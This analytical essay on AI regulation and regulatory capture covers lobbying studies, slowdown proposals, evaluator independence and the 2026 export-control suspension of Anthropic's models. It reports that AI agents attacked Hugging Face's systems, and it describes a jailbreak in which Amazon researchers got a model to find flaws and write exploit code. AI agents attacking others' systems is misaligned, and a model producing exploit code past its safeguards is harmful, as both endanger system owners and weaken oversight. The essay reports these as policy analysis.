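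The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most drastic of these bills. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law either. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. The magazine Reason argued in November that it would criminalise today's AI. That depends on how officials and courts would interpret the listed traits, since a broad reading could include models already on sale.

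The leading laboratories are unlikely to be behind this bill, because it would forbid the product they are all racing to build. A pause could still help them if companies could keep selling their existing models, because the firms that were ahead when it began would stay ahead until it ended.

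## Studies and records of who shapes the rules

The text of a bill shows whom it would bind, but not who persuaded legislators to write it that way. A letter asking for an amendment shows that a company tried to influence a rule, and a private meeting with a minister shows that it had access. Proof of capture also requires evidence that the outcome changed, but most research on AI companies measures attempts to influence rules.

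### Four studies of industry influence

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen of the experts described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts' main worry was that companies would bring about weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. These are informed opinions about how influence works, given before most current laws and bills existed, and they can't establish how often it succeeds.

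In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the industry's tactics into 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The researchers had collected 25 of the articles in their own discussion forum, and chose them because they concerned capture. They sampled the other 75 from searches of Reuters reports covering the months around three international AI summits.

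Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the forum but in only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. The "revolving door", in which people move between public office and industry jobs, appeared in 24 percent of the forum articles and 5 percent of the Reuters reports. The total of 249 therefore depends heavily on which articles were included. It also depends on judgment. Two people labelled each article separately, and before they compared notes they agreed completely on 21 articles and had no label in common on 35.

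Many of the instances would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. One of the largest categories is evasion of existing law, including copyright and privacy law. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking the law, but it hasn't turned a regulator away from the public interest. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how far capture occurs or whether the tactics changed any rule. Their list of the arguments used with the tactics is more useful. The two most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15), both of which favor less regulation.

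Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested a narrower theory called information capture, in which companies gain control by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. They collected the comments that people and organisations had sent to US federal agencies about 40 AI proposals and requests for information. After removing duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, they counted the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

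Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In a comment of typical length, a business cited about four sources and a university nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Just 38 of the 779 commenters made more than half of all self-citations, but more of these commenters were civil society groups than businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

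That conclusion is sound but limited. The information that regulators most need from a laboratory, such as the results of its internal tests, is usually unpublished, so a count of citations would miss it. Tran and colleagues also couldn't check outcomes, since many of the proposals had not led to a rule. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. That gives a company that badly wants a change good reason to try something other than a comment.

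In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine how companies use safety research to argue against binding law. They chose revealing statements rather than a sample, so they can't show how common the practice is. In 2023 OpenAI called the methods for evaluating AI risks "nascent". In 2024, discussing SB 1047, Amodei cited the same immaturity as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Yet the companies' voluntary safety policies use such evaluations to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Yew and Judge think the two positions reinforce each other, because the tests seem scientific enough to make a company's promises credible but too immature to write into law.

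The two positions can be consistent, because a test may be good enough to justify caution but not a fine. Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety methods fail. But the argument gets weaker as the tests improve, and Amodei now wants mandatory testing.

Yew and Judge also give examples of lobbying on behalf of open models. Google asked the European Union in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law contains a partial exemption. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. The EU exemption comes closer to showing that lobbying changed an outcome than anything in the other three studies, though many independent developers wanted it too. Large companies evidently lobby on both sides of the dispute over open models.

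### Lobbying and election money

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million on lobbying across all subjects in 2024. The filings list topics and totals, but they don't show whether a lobbyist asked for a stricter rule or a weaker one.

Election spending is easier to interpret because the groups announce what they want. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It favours one national framework over separate state laws, and the first candidate it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its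 own groups to spend on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards.

Leading the Future's initial commitments alone were at least five times Anthropic's gift, so most of the known money favoured lighter rules. All of this is evidence only of attempts to shape the rules. Some effects of such spending would leave no record. For example, a legislator who watched the campaign against Bores might quietly decide not to introduce a bill.

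### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI tried to soften the EU's AI Act the year before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Documents that Time magazine obtained in 2023 show OpenAI had told European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk. The version that the European Parliament later approved left out earlier wording that would have classed them that way. This is one of the few cases where a company's request closely matches a change in the text. However, Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same thing, and the lawmakers may simply have agreed with the companies.

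OpenAI also opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, saying that regulation of frontier models should be federal. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* points out that large parts of the industry fought even this narrow bill, although the federal government had already adopted an approach to AI safety led by industry expertise.

In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had earlier worked on SB 1047. The subpoena demanded private communications, including some about SB 53. OpenAI said it was looking for links between Encode and Elon Musk, whom it was fighting in court. That may well have been the reason, but a small charity like Encode would have felt the pressure either way.

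OpenAI's endorsement of the milder of the two Massachusetts bills fits the same pattern. Its request for an unspecified national framework also fits, though less clearly.

Anthropic's record is more mixed. In autumn 2026, someone leaked a draft bill that the company had shared with Congress. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. Calvin complained that the bill seemed to make it extremely hard for the government to block a company's AI systems. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or goodwill, including its support for SB 53, the delay of Mythos and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi accepts that the losses were substantial but thinks other considerations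 had compelled several of those decisions.

The draft bill is better evidence of what Anthropic wants from regulation than Amodei's sacrifices are, because it was a direct request to the people who write the law. The sacrifices show only that the company will sometimes give up revenue. But in an essay on 30 November, Amodei set out five elements he thinks any AI law should have, and thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei now opposes broad preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides most state ones. Either Anthropic changed its mind after the leak, or it considers the preemption in its draft narrower than Calvin does. The next text it sends to Congress should show which is true.

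### Amodei's proposal to slow down

The November essay was a sequel to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two would let researchers make a serious failure much less likely.

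The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step at once and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei conceded that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
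3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The other leading laboratories welcomed the proposal. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk endorsed the idea but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* adds that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the proposal and President Trump rejected it. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies".

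In the November essay, Amodei asked for much more from the law, in effect a form of licensing. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, summarises the proposals. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test it for dangers such as help with biological weapons. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the model's release and even its training, after a defined administrative process. Amodei also wanted a limit on how fast AI could improve itself.

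### Sacks's charge of capture

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, had been making this accusation for a year. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. That may be true, but a company can capture its regulator even if its leaders believe what they say.

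Sacks answered Amodei's September essay the day after Fortune reported on it, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He mainly argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow down whenever they like and should "stop pretending" that they need permission. He said that slowing down would earn them goodwill, and that if they didn't, everyone would know the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt.

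A laboratory's willingness to slow down alone is a poor test of its sincerity about regulation. Suppose that slowing down alone would cost it $10 billion, because customers would move to its rival, while slowing down together would cost it $1 billion. If it values the added safety at $5 billion, it will sincerely want a rule that binds both companies and still refuse to slow down first. Anthropic has since made a modest sacrifice of the kind Sacks asked for. In November it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

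Sacks also accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could form a cartel. This part of his charge is strong. Antitrust law generally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements leave each company with less to fear from the others. A limit on the pace of AI development would carry less of this risk if Congress wrote it after public hearings than if an exemption let a few laboratories set it among themselves. Amodei's second step could lead to either kind of limit. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that companies should work together voluntarily on standards until laws are in place, which is the riskier of the two approaches.

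A slowdown that bound only the two leaders would help their competitors, so Sacks's argument works only if the rules also restrict those competitors. Parts of Amodei's plan would. He wants to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators, and he supports tighter limits on chip sales to China and on unauthorised distillation of American models. These measures could preserve the leaders' advantage while they slow down, but they could also be necessary for the plan to work, since a slowdown that let less careful developers take the lead would not make anyone safer.

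Sacks's alternative is product liability. He argued that AI companies already face enormous lawsuits if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, so slowing down is good business. Liability works reasonably well for harms a company can afford to pay for. But a court can't collect more than a company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does much less to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $10 billion one.

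Sacks is also an interested party, as a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in AI companies. He needed ethics waivers in 2025 to advise the White House on AI.

### Whether METR is independent

METR studies whether AI companies are on track to lose control of their models, and it investigated the Hugging Face incident. Sacks claimed that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reported that METR gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It added that Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Hot Air alleged that Anthropic and people close to it control all the institutions that such regulation would rely on.

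METR states on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. It can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote earlier that it was open to donations from laboratory employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding (Barnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*).

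METR doesn't name Open Philanthropy among its supporters, but its list ends with "many others", so the omission doesn't disprove the claim. In 2022, Open Philanthropy made grants to the Alignment Research Center, the charity where METR began as a project. METR credits its first large institutional funding to the Audacious Project, a funding scheme housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced that money in October. The claim has some basis in METR's early history, but METR's published records don't confirm that it is true today.

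Those records do support Sacks's point about investors. METR lists Schmidt Sciences as a donor and also reports gifts recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first major investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also took part. Some of the people who pay for METR's work may therefore gain if Anthropic does well. But Tallinn also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, which suggests that profit is not his only concern.

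METR's behaviour is at least consistent with independence. According to thezvi, when METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. There is no good evidence for the allegation that Anthropic controls METR. But METR can only examine what the companies let it see, and its donor rules can't fix that dependence.

### Who pays the assessor and who can dismiss it

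Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside large banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, calls the evaluators' access permanent, but until a law requires it, it lasts only as long as Anthropic keeps its promise. Even bank supervisors can grow too close to the people they watch, a problem known as cultural capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks. Evaluators who share an office and a chat system with a laboratory's staff would face the same pressure to defer.

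Fees can create a stronger dependence than donations. The American Conservative also reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, 20 times the $10 million that ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions for CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic also announced a partnership to sell services built on Anthropic's models. If the report is right, Accenture has far more to lose by annoying Anthropic than METR does.

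The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

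Dean Ball's plan would leave this problem largely in place. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and wants the bodies to compete on cost and technical standards so that the better approaches win.

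Competition between assessors is useful only if developers want a good assessment. If one assessor requires $50 million of extra safety work and another requires $5 million for the same legal protection, a developer that mainly wants to avoid lawsuits will choose the second. Yew and Judge draw a comparison with credit-rating agencies, which earned their money from the banks whose bonds they rated. Ball anticipates a race to the bottom and relies on safeguards, including government oversight of the assessors, to prevent it. But officials would need enough expertise to spot a lax assessor, and a shortage of that expertise is a large part of the case for using private assessors.

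Sacks accused Amodei and Altman of wanting a process that replaces product liability. That describes Ball's plan better than any of Amodei's three steps.

Hassabis has proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. FINRA gets its money mainly from the firms it regulates, but they can't dismiss it or shop around for a gentler regulator, because nearly every firm that trades for the public has to belong. But members can still influence a regulator they have to join. In 1996 federal regulators censured FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, for failing to police dealers who kept their trading margins artificially wide, and found that those dealers had too much influence over it.

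An AI version of FINRA might be easier for its members to dominate, because it might have five or six of them, while FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. If fees were proportional to revenue and two companies earned three-quarters of the total revenue, those two would pay three-quarters of the budget. An independent board and a levy fixed by law would help, as would a waiting period before staff could take jobs at a laboratory.

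Sacks objects to the FINRA idea for a different reason. In August 2026 remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said the body would really be a government regulator and called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China moved ahead. Delays would be harmful, and Stern's study of medical devices suggests that small firms would suffer most. A legal deadline would limit the harm by letting a company release its model unless the body had found a specific danger by then.

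| Arrangement | Who pays the assessor | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's voluntary access | Donors; laboratories supply free model use | The laboratory, by ending access |
| Accenture, as reported | Anthropic | Anthropic, subject to the contract |
| FRONTIER Act assessors | The developer | The developer; the government can revoke the licence |
| Ball's private bodies | Probably the developers that join | The developer, by leaving or switching; the government |
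| A body modelled on FINRA | All member companies, through fees | No single company |
| Government testing | Taxpayers | The administration or Congress |

A laboratory cannot dismiss a federal tester as it can other testers, but an administration can, and it could also press the tester to find fault with a company it dislikes.

### Barriers to entry or weaker rules

The record contains more evidence of corrosive influence than of entry barriers. Companies and their investors have spent heavily to prevent or replace state laws, and in several cases a rule became weaker in the way they had asked. California's legislators cut back the early enforcement in SB 1047 after Anthropic requested it, and the European Parliament dropped the wording on general-purpose systems that OpenAI had opposed. In both cases there is good evidence that the company intended the change but weaker evidence that it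 caused it, because the lawmakers had other reasons to act and faced pressure from others. This evidence falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving corrosive capture, but it comes closer to proof than the evidence of entry barriers does.

The evidence for entry-barrier capture consists almost entirely of requests rather than enacted rules. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, and Amodei now asks for the government to have the power to block models, but no American legislature has passed either. The state laws enacted so far put most of their duties on the largest developers. Both men also asked for rules that would bind their own companies first, so using those rules to keep out competitors would burden their own companies too. Any barrier that does appear will more likely come from details such as how many testers the government licenses, how long approval takes, and whether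 existing laboratories help choose the testers.

One law could also loosen the rules for leading companies while making it harder for new ones to compete. Suppose Congress replaced several state laws that together cost a leading laboratory $30 million a year with a single federal testing rule that cost $20 million a year. The laboratory would save $10 million a year, but a start-up that had been exempt from the state laws and was not exempt from the federal rule would have to pay an additional $20 million a year.

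## The 2026 federal restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models

Between 12 June and 8 July 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of its own. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so officials used export controls against Anthropic and asked OpenAI to limit its launch. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials or from Anthropic, and the government and Anthropic still disagree about what happened.

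### From Mythos Preview to the June order

Anthropic restricted Mythos before any official did. In April it limited an early version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The White House later asked the company not to widen access.

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. In February it had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. No American company had received that label before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

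In May the administration drafted an executive order on advanced AI and then shelved it. Lawfare judged the draft about as mild as a serious response to the danger could be. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to anyone else. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a revised version on 2 June with a 30-day limit, which gave these officials most of the cut they wanted. Chatham House says the cut reportedly followed lobbying.

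The signed order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government such a model for up to 30 days, and may work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. Because the 30 days come before the release to partners, the public could wait much longer than a month.

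Participation is voluntary. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models, but a later clause expressly preserves officials' powers under other laws. The order also gives companies no rights enforceable in court. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used a power it holds under another law.

### The letter of 12 June

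On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber-defenders, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

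On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an Anthropic source who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

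Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The export regulations require a licence for certain sales, and they let the Commerce Department privately inform a single company that this requirement covers one of its products or customers. Because the letter applies an existing rule, the department doesn't have to publish a new one. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that usually makes agencies take public comments. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control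 bureau, told Congress in July that these letters don't necessarily go through the review by other departments that licence applications get (S&P Global, 2026).

The department had used these letters before, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. In April 2025, one blocked Nvidia from exporting its H20 chip to China, and the company took a $5.5 billion charge. National Law Review notes that the only public record of that letter is Nvidia's investor filing. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering nearly all foreigners everywhere. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls that breadth unprecedented.

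### Whether using a model is an export

The legal basis of the letter was weak. Export rules control the "release" of technology to foreigners, but a Fable user sends questions and receives answers over the internet without ever seeing the model's weights. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that this is a service, much like the cloud computing that the department has long treated as outside its rules. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

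Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, as Anthropic has warned. The essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. An engineer can, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude that version. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make a model a controlled release when it doesn't do so for software.

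Lutnick also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from specified countries, including China and Russia, to justify a ban that covered Canadians and Germans. Anthropic negotiated rather than suing, but Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

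Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Officials had learned that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The researchers had prompted the model to find software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws were minor and already known. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new frontier models, because no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

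Two weeks later Anthropic published test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If the results are right, a Chinese spy agency could have used Kimi to get everything in Amazon's report despite the suspension. This is good evidence that the suspended model added little risk, but it covers only what Amazon's researchers got the model to produce. A bypass that unlocks a harmless task might also unlock a dangerous one. Anthropic says this one did not, but the government has not published its own assessment.

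Other facts remain in dispute:

- David Sacks said that Amodei refused the administration's request, which left it no choice but to impose the controls. Anthropic's source said the company got a 90-minute deadline without any details of the threat.
- Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, as the office that does such work. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.
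- If the government did approve Fable's release, it reversed itself within three days. Officials have not explained publicly whether Amazon's report was the only new information.

A government that approves a model and then learns of a serious flaw should be able to reverse its approval. This decision is hard to judge mainly because outsiders can't tell how serious officials thought the flaw was.

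### Partial relief and the GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Chatham House reports that all of these trusted partners were American. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with a new filter that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

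Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models, lend staff and computing power for testing, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how severe a jailbreak is, based partly on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow. One person familiar with the dispute said such a scale might have made the June export controls unnecessary, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. But it would also mean that a few large companies had written the test officials use to judge everyone's models.

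OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on the same day as Lutnick's second letter. Altman had planned an open launch, but said that at the government's request only a small group of trusted partners would get the model at first. Reports differ on how much say officials had over these customers. OpenAI said it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which may mean only that it sent a list. Dawn reported that the government would approve each customer, while National Law Review reported that it would approve certain customers.

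On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. That may be literally true, but OpenAI had held back its product for 12 days while it negotiated with officials. Altman called the process "very productive".

### Amazon's part and the evidence of favouritism

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly raised the jailbreak with the White House on 11 June. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy spoke by phone to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and that the administration contacted Amodei afterwards. Kessler would not confirm or deny Jassy's involvement, but told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon said it doesn't share details of such discussions.

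Restrictions on Anthropic's models could both help and hurt Amazon, which develops competing models but also invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models through its cloud service. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which summarises an account in Politico, does not report that Jassy asked for a ban. A company that finds a security flaw in a partner's product and tells the government may simply be doing what the June order encouraged. Amazon's call is evidence that one company can trigger government action against another, but not that Amazon wanted this result.

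Evidence that the administration was punishing Anthropic is stronger but still circumstantial. EFF argues that the export controls continued the government's retaliation over the Pentagon contract. In August a federal judge struck down one of the supply-chain designations that the administration had already imposed on Anthropic over the contract dispute, partly for violating the company's First Amendment rights. In September an appeals court upheld another designation, made under a different statute. The June letter also applied only to Anthropic, although the company says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do everything in Amazon's report and stayed on sale.

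Several points count against this explanation. The person close to Anthropic said officials approved Fable three days before the letter, which would be odd if they wanted to hurt the company. Officials also lifted the controls in less than three weeks, and they restricted OpenAI too. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). OpenAI did get gentler treatment, since it delayed a launch while Anthropic had to withdraw a product already in use. But OpenAI also had the advantage of seeing what happened to Anthropic first.

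OpenAI, Google and SpaceX competed with Anthropic and could have gained from the suspension. No public record shows that any of them asked for it.

### The unpublished August framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. They finished by 1 August and briefed companies at the White House on 4 August. In July, thezvi reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* says the leading laboratories had not seen the details before the briefing.

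The White House decided not to publish the framework, so its contents are known only through people who attended. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't define either condition. It excludes open-weight models. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer stores the model in a high-security environment and limits its own employees' access to it. Officials from several agencies share the review.

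Smaller laboratories had reason to worry. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that only a handful of companies took part, and that the others feared customers would come to prefer "government-approved" models. A cautious customer might well ask for a reviewed model, and a small developer can't easily seek a review under rules it hasn't read. Staff may also need security clearances to deal with classified tests, and a large company can arrange those clearances more easily.

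Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that by September even companies inside the process still did not know how to start a review, who would see their models, or which models the framework covered. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. There is a fair argument for keeping the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass a test it had seen. But that argument doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model or the names of the reviewing agencies.

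### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised controls on their models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

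This was a surprising turn for an administration that had recalled a commercial model three months earlier. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no government auditor and sets no common testing method. Instead, the six companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. If Congress or an agency later adopted those standards, the largest companies would have written the first draft of the rules for the rest of the industry.

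On 3 December, the administration set dates for the promises. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. The dates make it easier for outsiders to notice if a company does nothing, but not to learn whether an auditor found anything wrong, because the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

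### Licensing without a licensing law

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the order, the export controls and the GPT-5.6 preview together amount to licensing, though no single step does. The Foundation for American Innovation has very different politics, but its *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) similarly called the voluntary programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

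The description fits some of the measures better than others.

| Measure | Legal force over companies | Published by the government | Risk of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | None | Yes | Weaker prospects for contracts and early access |
| Letter to Anthropic | Licence requirement, on disputed authority | No | Criminal and civil penalties |
| GPT-5.6 request | None | No | Possibly a similar letter |
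| August framework | None | No | Possibly a similar letter |
| September accord | None | Yes | Loss of official goodwill |

The letter to Anthropic imposed an actual licence, though only for exports. The term "de facto licensing" best fits the GPT-5.6 preview, because OpenAI waited for officials although no law or order required it to. In July, a congressman asked Kessler, who runs export controls, whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the pathway in the June order. His answer makes the voluntary review work much like a mandatory one.

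The accord is a weak example because the companies chose its terms, mostly supervise themselves, and face no stated penalty. It looks more like an attempt to avoid regulation than like a licence.

The Cato Institute objects mainly to the administration's discretion. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on AI, has said that the administration will probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". No statute defines cooperation. Cato fears that a president could punish a company for a model's political opinions while citing security, and the Center for American Progress raises the possibility that officials could give one political party early access to a model before an election. Neither is known to have happened, but the framework's secrecy would make it hard to find out.

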